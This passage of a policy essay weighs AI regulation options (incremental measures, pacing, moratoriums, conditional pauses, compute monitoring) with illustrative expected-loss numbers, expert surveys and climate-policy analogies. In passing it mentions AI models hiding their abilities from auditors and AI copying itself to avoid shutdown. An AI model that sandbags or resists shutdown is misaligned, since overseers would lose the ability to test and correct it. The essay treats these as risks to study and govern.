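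Even if Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI Futures Project on the dates, they would still disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary methods of control, such as limiting what an AI system can access, can keep AI safe even if nobody solves the problem of giving it the right goals. The AI Futures Project agrees for weak systems but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes much more capable than people. Which side is right affects how much each option would reduce the risk.

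### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a good position between the two views. Their AI as Normal Technology newsletter describes each view as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another, so someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale.

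This seems right about theories, but a minister doesn't need a third theory to think there is a 30% chance that the AI 2027 team is right and a 70% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities have no solid basis, and that nobody knows even whether some policies would help or do harm. That is a good reason to treat the 30% as a rough guess and to check whether 10% or 50% would lead to a different choice.

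They also argue, in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compromise is a natural instinct for policymakers but "unlikely to work" here. Some measures, such as transparency, help whichever view is right and need no compromise. Others help if one view is right but do harm if the other is, so a compromise gives neither side what it needs.

Suppose a strict licensing law would lower the expected loss by 6 if AI 2027 is right and raise it by 2 if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The law is worth having if the chance that AI 2027 is right is above 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. A law half as strict, with half the benefit and half the harm, has the same threshold. It is never the best choice, because the full law is better above 25% and no law is better below it.

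That result depends on the good and the harm shrinking in proportion, and often they don't. In the illustrative numbers, pacing gets 60% of the extra risk reduction that a moratorium offers over incremental measures, for about 23% of the extra cost, so it is the best choice over a wide range of risk estimates. Whether a compromise works therefore depends on the particular policy, and showing that the two theories are incompatible doesn't settle it.

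Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is healthy on research funding. A budget is easy to divide, and researchers probably learn more from the first money spent on a neglected question than from the last money spent on a popular one. They want more of the money to go to questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals use it. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on concerns like bias and fairness at the main AI conferences already outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) by at least ten to one. Both sides agree that governments should fund research, but they would still disagree about how to divide the budget.

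They also disagree about how much weight to give to restrictions on people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think requiring a licence to build AI would do that. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against discrimination by AI, a harm that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, would pass the same test. A minister who accepts the principle should treat strong measures as more harmful, and so set a higher threshold for adopting them. The principle also makes agreement among experts valuable in itself, because a belief that few reasonable people reject can justify stronger measures.

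### Does support for strong measures track risk estimates?

If people's risk estimates affect their choice among strong options more than among mild ones, surveys should show that support for a ban varies with how dangerous respondents think AI is, while support for testing is high at almost every level of concern. The evidence fits this pattern, but there isn't much of it.

Experts agree strongly on mild measures. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts at companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should adopt each of five measures: tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before release, audits by outsiders, restrictions on how people can use a model,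 and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A large majority also thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

These answers are now dated, and they came from people already working on the subject. The statements were also about what companies should do, which is easier to agree with than a law that forces them to do it. Most importantly, when 98% of respondents agree, we can't use the survey to tell whether their agreement depends on their view of the risk, because there are almost no dissenters to compare them with.

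Field's survey of 111 AI experts is more useful because the respondents disagreed about the danger. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Agreement that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time averaged 2.14, 2.29 and 1.86, in the same order. The industry group was the most dismissive of the risks, but it also disagreed most with the criticism of safety work.

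Field also asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Their answers correlated strongly with how serious they thought the risk was. People who answered "soon" leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4, while people who answered "never" averaged 1.8. "Never" is close to a permanent ban, so this is some evidence that views on strong measures are more closely related to views on risk than views on safety work are.

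This is weak evidence, though. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and many of those came from a single fellowship programme. A preferred date also doesn't show which policy someone supports, since they could want AI to arrive late and still oppose a law to delay it. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are eager for advanced AI convince themselves that it is safe.

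Strong measures can divide people for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that covered six economic policies. A typical question was answered by 62 economists, 43 AI experts, 36 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 236 members of the public. Between 69% and 79% of each group supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, but only 14% of the economists supported a government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public.

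The groups made fairly similar forecasts of how AI would affect the economy, and forecasts varied more within each group than between them. So the split over the job guarantee probably has little to do with AI. The economists expected the guarantee to bring more people into work than any of the other policies, but most still did not support it. Sweeping policies give people more to object to, so some of the opposition to a moratorium may likewise be about government power or economic growth.

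The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts would be a natural place to study this, since it questions the same people repeatedly over three years. So far it has mostly asked what will happen rather than what should happen. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone could expect such a restriction and still oppose it. Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel in 2025, the institute had to revise its account of one result because the question had asked people to predict other people's judgements.

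None of these surveys asked the same people both to estimate risk under a stated baseline and to rank named options. A short survey that did both could test the idea directly.

### Eight weeks of argument

Longer discussion may not resolve expert disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. The median concerned participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%.

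Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also agreed that AI would probably become powerful, and both put the chance of AI outperforming people at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about how long AI would take to become much more capable than that, and what would happen then. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

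Disagreement about when AI will become dangerous matters more for some policy options than for others. Someone who expects the danger in the 25th century has little reason to halt AI now, but may well want governments to learn how to test it.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

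An answer that doesn't close the gap can still be useful if it changes what someone chooses. In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, a concerned person who starts at 25% has a 1 in 5 chance of falling to 6.2%, and otherwise rises to 29.7%. In the illustrative numbers, pacing is the best option between 6% and 30%. Both results fall just inside that range, so this person would choose pacing whatever the answer was. If pacing were unavailable, the answer would decide between incremental measures and a moratorium, and would be worth about 0.9.

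In the institute's example, a sceptic who starts at 1% has a 1 in 5 chance of moving up to 3.37% and otherwise moves down to 0.41%. The rise crosses the 2% threshold between doing nothing and incremental measures, but learning the answer is worth only about 0.03. A question can therefore look equally informative to both sides and still matter much more to one of them.

One sceptic in the study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both are "too damn high". That holds for very cheap measures but not for the illustrative menu, where the best choice is the baseline at 1% and pacing at 25%.

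### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

According to the illustrative numbers, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should not support even incremental measures, because the threshold for supporting them is 2%. Yet many sceptics do, probably because audits and incident reports have other benefits, such as catching security flaws and ordinary accidents. If those benefits were worth 0.19 on the illustrative scale, the net cost of incremental measures would fall from 0.2 to 0.01, and the threshold to 0.1%. The sceptic would then support them mainly to prevent ordinary harm, and the concerned person mainly to prevent catastrophe.

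Superforecasters have reason to worry about AI harms short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, they put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%.

Legal scholars call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a rule but not on why it is right. Countries with very different religions and political systems agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon, and the eight-week experiment suggests AI risk is one. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that common ground on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs. The AI Futures Project describes the two as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

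Unresolved disagreements about the reasons for a policy matter again when circumstances change. Both teams want auditors to test the most advanced models, but they would probably disagree about what to do if the auditors caught a model hiding its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers should deal with during development and after release. The AI 2027 team would probably worry that a more capable model would hide its abilities too well for anyone to notice, and want the company to stop.

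Vague wording can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Almost everyone can endorse "responsible AI development", but disagreements appear when someone drafts a law.

A successful agreement may create a different problem if politicians treat it as final. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, and expected several to stay above 10% even with pragmatic measures. People who believe this will ask for more as soon as the first law passes, and allies who thought that law was enough may feel misled. Both sides could make this less likely by writing down, alongside the rule they share, what each would want if the rule failed or a test went badly.

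Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason to start with the shared rules anyway. They expect even the easy rules to be hard to carry out, and they think radical measures have little hope if governments can't manage the easy ones.

### Rules that cost sceptics little if they are right

Sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement should expect some strong rules to burden companies very little. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its proposal that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI is about to speed up its own development enormously, the rule causes a long delay. If AI can't do that, older models are nearly as good for research as new ones, and the rule hardly slows anyone down.

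As an illustration, suppose the nine-month rule costs 0.1 if self-improvement is slow and 2 if it is fast, and removes 40% of the risk, all of which lies in the fast case. A sceptic gives fast self-improvement a 5% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it happens, for an overall risk of 1%. The sceptic expects the rule to cost about 0.2 and prevent a loss of 0.4, so it is worth having. The sceptic should reject pacing that costs 2 whatever happens, because it would prevent the same loss of 0.4. Someone who shares the 20% estimate but gives fast self-improvement an 80% chance would also support the rule, expecting it to cost about 1.6 and prevent a loss of 6.4.

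Two people can support the same strong rule while disagreeing about the thing that makes it strong. Such a rule works better than a compromise between their positions, because the sceptic has to give something up only if the sceptic was mistaken.

The policy would have drawbacks even if the sceptics are right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so researchers would lose some useful tools even if progress stayed gradual. Companies would have to let outside auditors monitor how they use AI. A sceptic might also object on principle to the government telling companies which tools to use.

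The rule may also be hardest to keep when it matters most. Sceptics would have agreed to it because they expected it to make little difference. If self-improvement took off, the rule would suddenly constrain companies heavily, and they would press the government for exemptions, probably by citing competition with China.

Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted to pause only if tests find dangerous capabilities. This option has a similar appeal, because a sceptic who expects the tests to find nothing expects no pause. The sceptic's expected loss then depends on how often the tests raise false alarms, so a sceptic should ask about that before agreeing to such a rule. If a moratorium means a loss of 8, a 2% chance of a mistaken one means an expected loss of 0.16, which is less than the loss from incremental measures. A 20% chance means an expected loss of 1.6, almost as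 much as pacing.

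## Deciding now when the options may change later

So far the minister has chosen once from a fixed list of options, but a choice made this year can add options to next year's list or remove them. For example, a minister who can't yet bring about a moratorium could start building the means to impose one, the "off switch" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants, and decide later whether to use it.

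The means of slowing AI development would mostly involve computer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the institute, describes a system in which governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips as they leave the factories. They would also restrict research that lets people train dangerous models with less computing power. People could still use existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "pause button", modelled partly on controls on nuclear and chemical weapons. Some of this work has begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible.

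None of this commits a government to halting AI development. Barnett notes that a government would need much the same tools to slow AI down or to make companies use particular safety techniques.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this kind of choice in decisions about wild land, beginning with Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a simple version. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent, and the planner will know more about what the land is worth by the time of the later decision.

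Suppose developing a valley is worth 6, while preserving it will turn out to be worth 10 or 0, with equal chances. Preserving it is worth 5 on average, so a planner who compares averages will develop it. A planner who waits can preserve the valley if that proves to be worth 10 and develop it if not, for an average of 8. The extra 2 is the *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

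The planner should wait unless developing early would bring in more than 2 in the meantime.

Fisher shows that option value is never negative and that it is a value of information, like the one the minister calculated for studies of AI risk. The information is worth something only if the planner hasn't built on the land yet. If the planner will learn nothing, keeping the choice open has no option value.

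Option value can also count against a precaution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Money spent to monitor chips cannot be recovered even if AI turns out to be harmless, and a moratorium that nobody ever lifted would be as permanent as building in the valley.

### What the means to pause are worth

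Suppose the minister has only the baseline and incremental measures today, and pacing is unavailable. Building the means to pause costs 0.3 and gives a 40% chance that the minister can use the moratorium later, with the same cost and effect as before. The other 60% is the chance that something prevents this, such as another government refusing inspections.

As before, the adviser who puts the risk at 50% expects a moratorium to reduce the loss by 17.2. A 40% chance of that reduction is worth 6.9, more than 20 times the cost of the means.

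The adviser who puts the risk at 5% would not use a moratorium today. But suppose this adviser sees a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will raise the estimate to 50%, and otherwise expects it to fall to about zero. The average is still 5%, because an adviser who expected the estimate to rise on average should raise it now. The means to impose a moratorium later would be useful in one case out of ten, so they are worth a tenth of what they are worth to an adviser already at 50%, or 0.69. An adviser at 5% who expects to learn nothing would never use them.

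| Risk estimate today | What the adviser expects to learn | Value of having the means | Value after paying 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 5% | One-in-ten chance of a rise to 50%, otherwise a fall to zero | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5% | Nothing | 0 | −0.3 |

If nobody will learn anything more about the risk, building the means is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 17%. If evidence will either raise the estimate to 50% or lower it to zero, the threshold drops to about 2%, and the dispute between 5% and 50% no longer affects the decision. The dispute that matters is then over how much people will learn while there is still time to act. The adviser who puts the risk at 5% should support building the means if there is at least a 4.4% chance that evidence will raise the estimate to 50% in time.

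Someone who puts the risk below about 1.8% should not give up 0.3 for the means, because even a perfect forecast would not make the means worth that much. They might still support them for other reasons. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the ability to monitor and restrict advanced AI would also help against terrorism and instability between countries.

The adviser at 5% could instead suggest building the means only after alarming evidence arrives, which would save the 0.3 in nine cases out of ten. Waiting would be worth 0.49 if a late start still gave a 30% chance of success, and 0.31 if it gave only a 20% chance. Starting now is worth 0.39, so it is the better choice if delay would cut the chance of success from 40% to below about 24%.

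### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

Some of the changes that are hardest to reverse come from more efficient training. The computing power needed for a given level of ability is estimated to fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would have to watch groups of chips a third as large each year to keep the same control. After five years the groups would be about 240 times smaller. If a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model, inspecting data centres would be pointless.

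Training a dangerous model could close off the option even if nobody released it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to monitor very small groups of chips as well as large ones. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because no country could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

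The reversible problems are mostly political, such as countries refusing inspections or AI companies gaining influence over governments. Some political changes are harder to undo. For example, people and businesses might come to depend on advanced AI so heavily that they would not accept a halt.

These are one research group's judgements, and the institute that employs Barnett favours a halt. But if the judgements are roughly right, the adviser whose estimate is 5% has little reason to wait for more evidence before building the means to halt, because starting late could make success much less likely.

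### Why people who disagree can sign the same statement

The calculation suggests how more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The statement asked for tools to slow AI, not for a slowdown, so someone who thought a pause today would be a mistake could still sign it. The signers didn't give risk estimates, but their comments differ a good deal in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow it down. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change society as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

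Anthropic had taken a similar position a month earlier in *When AI builds itself*, which described the possibility of AI systems building their successors and argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt and accept that others don't, but think the ability to stop "should be uncontroversial". Some people who want AI to advance quickly have gone further and supported slowing down. Rao (2026) sums up their argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

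Signing a statement is easy, though, so it is weak evidence of what people will support when governments have to pay for inspectors or companies have to let them in. A signer who thinks nobody will use the tools has little reason to object to asking for them.

Some voluntary steps companies have taken may also be more useful as preparation than as delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. Delaying the training of one model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland still values the waiting period as practice for longer ones.

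### Deciding in advance what would trigger a pause

A government can also decide today what evidence would make it pause later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. Companies training models above a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable.

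Such a *conditional pause* restricts companies less today than an immediate one, since they can carry on until the evidence changes, and it lets researchers keep learning. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because researchers learn a great deal about advanced systems by building and testing them. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, objected that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time. Amodei agrees that pausing made little sense then, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

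Waiting is risky because the evidence might not arrive in time. Suppose the minister could impose a moratorium at any moment, and a warning would normally reveal beforehand whether catastrophe was coming. For the adviser at 50%, an immediate moratorium has an expected loss of 28. Waiting has an expected loss of 24.1 if the warning always comes in time, and that loss rises by about 2.1 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that it doesn't. This adviser should therefore prefer an immediate moratorium if that chance is above about 18%. The adviser at 5% should prefer the conditional pause even if the warning might never come, because without a warning they would choose incremental measures anyway.

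There are reasons to expect warnings to come late. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* discusses a "surgical pause", timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, and points out that people may not know when that moment is near. Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore recommends stopping well before anyone trains a dangerous system. Testing a finished model happens too late to prevent its training.

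A limit on computing power applies before training starts, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers would revise the limit every couple of months as training becomes more efficient.

Tests also produce unclear results. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly affect a model's score, and that Britain's AI safety institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would persuade sceptics. For example, a controlled trial of whether people with no expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help would be much more convincing than a high score on a biology exam.

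Other researchers want the burden of proof to be on developers to show that a model is safe, not on the government to show that it is dangerous. Who has that burden decides what happens when a test result is unclear. The adviser at 5% would want development to continue, while the adviser at 50% would want it to stop. The two could therefore both support a conditional pause but disagree about where the treaty should place the burden of proof.

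Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made another kind of conditional commitment, which depends on what others do. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Neither condition includes a threshold for how dangerous AI would have to be. Anthropic noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

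### If someone misuses the means

Tools that can stop dangerous AI can also stop harmless AI, or AI that a government's opponents are using. Barnett and Scher recommend building the tools, but they acknowledge that the world could get stuck with harmful values or rulers. They rate this risk as medium under their plan, and the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low.

A leading company might also benefit from a rule that froze its competitors behind it. An article in the Miami Herald noted that Anthropic's June proposal came three days after the company announced a first step towards selling its shares to the public. The article argued that a credible pause favours whoever gets to define a responsible one.

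Even a well-meant pause might go on too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, compares earlier moratoriums. Biologists temporarily halted some genetic engineering research in 1974, and the US government temporarily paused certain experiments on making viruses more dangerous in 2014. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground became part of a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how to write conditions for relaxing or ending an agreement into the agreement itself, since restrictions would eventually end under most proposals.

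The illustrative numbers show how much of this danger an adviser should accept. If AI carried no risk, a needless moratorium would be a loss of 8. For the adviser at 5% who expects to learn, the means have a net value of 0.39, so a chance of more than about 5% of a needless moratorium would outweigh the benefit. If that moratorium also became permanent and the world lost life-extending medicines, the loss might be nearer 29, and a chance of just over 1% would be enough to outweigh the benefit. Two advisers who agree completely about AI could therefore disagree about building the means because one trusts governments more.

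Campaigning for a pause could also do harm even if no pause happens. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way that biology is, and that calls for a ban make it harder to win support for better measures such as safety tests and release criteria. This objection applies mainly to demanding a moratorium now, and less to monitoring equipment that would also help enforce the milder measures.

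### How rivals might react

A country that prepares to pause reveals something about its plans, and other countries may respond. Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand so they could keep working in secret. A company might also rush to finish a model before the rules took effect.

If reactions like these raised the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, the means would no longer be worthwhile for the adviser at 5% who expects to learn. The adviser at 50% could accept a rise of about nine points. An expert on foreign governments could probably help the first adviser more than an AI expert could.

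Preparation might instead make rivals more cooperative. Lifland, who thinks a safe path to superintelligence would take many years, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Lifland's plan relies on Chinese leaders believing that the gesture is sincere, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. In June, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an article that questioned why Anthropic was calling for a pause and pointed to reports that the company had just filed for a share sale that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. A US government that paid for inspections of its own companies would probably be harder to dismiss in this way than a company's essay.

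### Does calling a pause impossible make it so?

Whether a treaty is possible depends partly on whether people try for one, and people are less likely to try if they have heard that it is impossible. In the earlier moratorium example, an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above about 20%, but an attempt with a 10% chance is worthwhile only above 34%. A president who puts the risk at 30% would therefore try if told that the chance of success was 30%, but not if told that it was 10%. If the leaders of several countries heard the 10% forecast, none of them would try, no treaty would follow, and the forecast would appear correct.

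John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Many people at rival companies might privately want to slow down, but each would hesitate if they thought they were the only one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to a game in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by refusing. Common knowledge doesn't remove that incentive, so the companies would still need a way to check on one another.

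Some judgements that a pause is infeasible may be too hasty. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination difficult, and notes that some of the people racing to build AI say it is a huge and imminent danger. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue from Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The opponent has good reasons against a one-sided pause, but they don't show that an agreement is impossible.

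*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, by contrast, argues that superintelligence lacks the qualities that made twentieth-century crises manageable, and that the old strategies appeal mainly because they are familiar. If this is right, a treaty would fail no matter how hopeful people were.

The events of 2026 give the self-fulfilling view some support, because an option that many people had dismissed became a subject of negotiation within months. According to Axios, support for slowing down had come mostly from AI's critics and academics. In June, Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and by late summer Altman was telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down.

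But the change in what people said was probably not the main cause. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the new mood to a series of incidents and warnings from AI researchers. The incidents gave people evidence about the danger as well as about one another's views, so the two effects are hard to separate. The council also thinks the companies' competing interests could still prevent a slowdown. Public opinion had already moved towards caution by October. An Associated Press-NORC poll that month, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

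In November, after signing the July statement, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz reported that Amodei would back a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze. If he holds both views, he objects largely to a pause that China could ignore or evade, a problem governments can work on. In his November essay, he also praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

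Barnett's list suggests that optimism about a treaty could help with only some problems. Countries that refuse inspections can change their minds, and are more likely to if their leaders expect an agreement. But believing that a treaty is possible won't make training expensive again or recover a dangerous model that someone has already copied.

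## How climate, environmental and medical assessments handle options

Experts have assessed climate change, toxic chemicals, construction projects and medicines for decades, and in each field someone has had to decide which responses the experts would consider. The rules vary by field. US law requires government agencies to compare alternatives, England's health service settles the list of treatments before it reviews the evidence, and climate scientists had no clear rule for a long time.

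### Two definitions of climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, has defined climate change as any change in the climate over time, whatever the cause. The definition in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate, covers only changes that people cause by altering the atmosphere.

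Roger Pielke Jr. (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, argued that the UN climate treaty's definition of climate change distorted climate policy. Governments can cut emissions (mitigation) or prepare for the effects of a changing climate (adaptation). Under the treaty, strengthening a sea wall counts as adaptation only if emissions are making the sea more dangerous. Governments therefore had to settle how much of a change people had caused before they could justify the wall as climate policy.

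Pielke asks students to imagine that the climate is changing exactly as it is now, but because the Sun has become slightly brighter. Someone in every class says that no policy is needed because the change is natural. Another student then points out that people on the coast would still want stronger houses and hurricane insurance. The cause of the warming matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to cut emissions, but very little to one deciding whether to build a sea wall. The treaty used one definition of climate change for both decisions, which made the dispute over the cause look decisive for adaptation too.

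This had practical effects. At the 2004 climate talks in Buenos Aires, poor countries complained that the main international fund would pay only for the part of a flood defence that matched the extra harm from climate change. They had to calculate that part, which was expensive, and find the rest of the money elsewhere. The definition also affected how costs and benefits were counted. Pielke found that one IPCC report counted both the costs and the benefits of mitigation, but only the costs of adaptation. Suppose a wall costs 10 and prevents damage worth 4 from climate change and 12 from ordinary storms. It is worth building, but assessors who ignored the ordinary storms would conclude that it isn't.

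Pielke also thinks the treaty encouraged people to argue over the science. Its goal is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, so anyone who wanted a country to join had to show that warming would be dangerous there. In 2003, some Russian scientists thought warming would help Russian farmers, and campaigners planned a report on how it would harm the country.

Defenders of the treaty had argued as early as 1996 that the two definitions would usually be equivalent, especially in projections for the next century. That is reasonable for projections, but it doesn't help a country trying to pay for protection against this year's floods. The treaty's definition also had a sensible purpose, because negotiators wanted a treaty about emissions, and cutting emissions works only if emissions are the cause.

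In a 2004 exchange in *Science*, Indur Goklany, a US government analyst, calculated that halting climate change would reduce the number of people at risk of malaria in the 2080s by at most 3.5%. Measures such as bed nets and insecticide could halve malaria deaths much sooner for $1.25 billion a year or less. David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, replied that there was no real choice between acting on climate change and acting on poverty and disease. Pielke says this avoids the issue. King's answer works if governments can pay for both, but if the money comes from the same budget, someone has to compare them.

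Adaptation has since gained a larger place in climate policy, and the 2015 Paris Agreement includes a global goal for it. But according to the OECD, only a little over a quarter of rich countries' climate finance for poorer ones went to adaptation in 2022. The definition may explain only a small part of this, since investors can earn money from a solar farm but usually can't from a sea wall.

### How carbon removal became a standard assumption

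The IPCC's reports also include pathways, which describe how energy use, farming and emissions could change over the century. Researchers produce them with computer models, typically by giving a model a temperature limit and a list of technologies with their costs. The model then calculates the cheapest way to stay within the limit.

The list came to include bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, and power stations would burn them and capture the gas, which would then be buried. Hardly anyone was doing this, but it looked cheap, partly because the models discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $100 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 60 years counts as about $5 now. In the cheapest pathway, emissions often fell slowly and the excess was removed later. In the IPCC's 2014 report, the vast majority of the pathways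 likely to keep warming below 2°C relied heavily on the technology.

Carbon removal became prominent in climate pathways before any government had chosen it as a policy. Some governments, including those of Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom, then began to investigate it. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, suggest that pathways have a "world-making" power, because they can create new political realities as well as describe possible ones. Their earlier article, *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017), warned that climate projections may come to work as a kind of regulatory science, which would make it harder for the IPCC to appear neutral.

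Critics fear that the prospect of removing carbon later gives governments an excuse to put off expensive emissions cuts now. In 2016 the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued that governments should assume in their planning that carbon removal will not work on a large scale.

In the modellers' defence, governments had asked how to meet a temperature limit, and carbon removal was one possible answer. Without it, many models could not produce a scenario that stayed below 2°C. But governments would have wanted to know that, because it would have shown that the limit required much faster cuts or was already out of reach.

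The minister's list of AI policies could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an adviser added a future method of controlling AI that cost 1 and removed 80% of the risk. It would have the lowest expected loss whether the risk was 5% or 50%, so the dispute between the two advisers would no longer matter, even though nobody has invented the method. The adviser should instead list "fund research into the method" and include the chance that the research fails.

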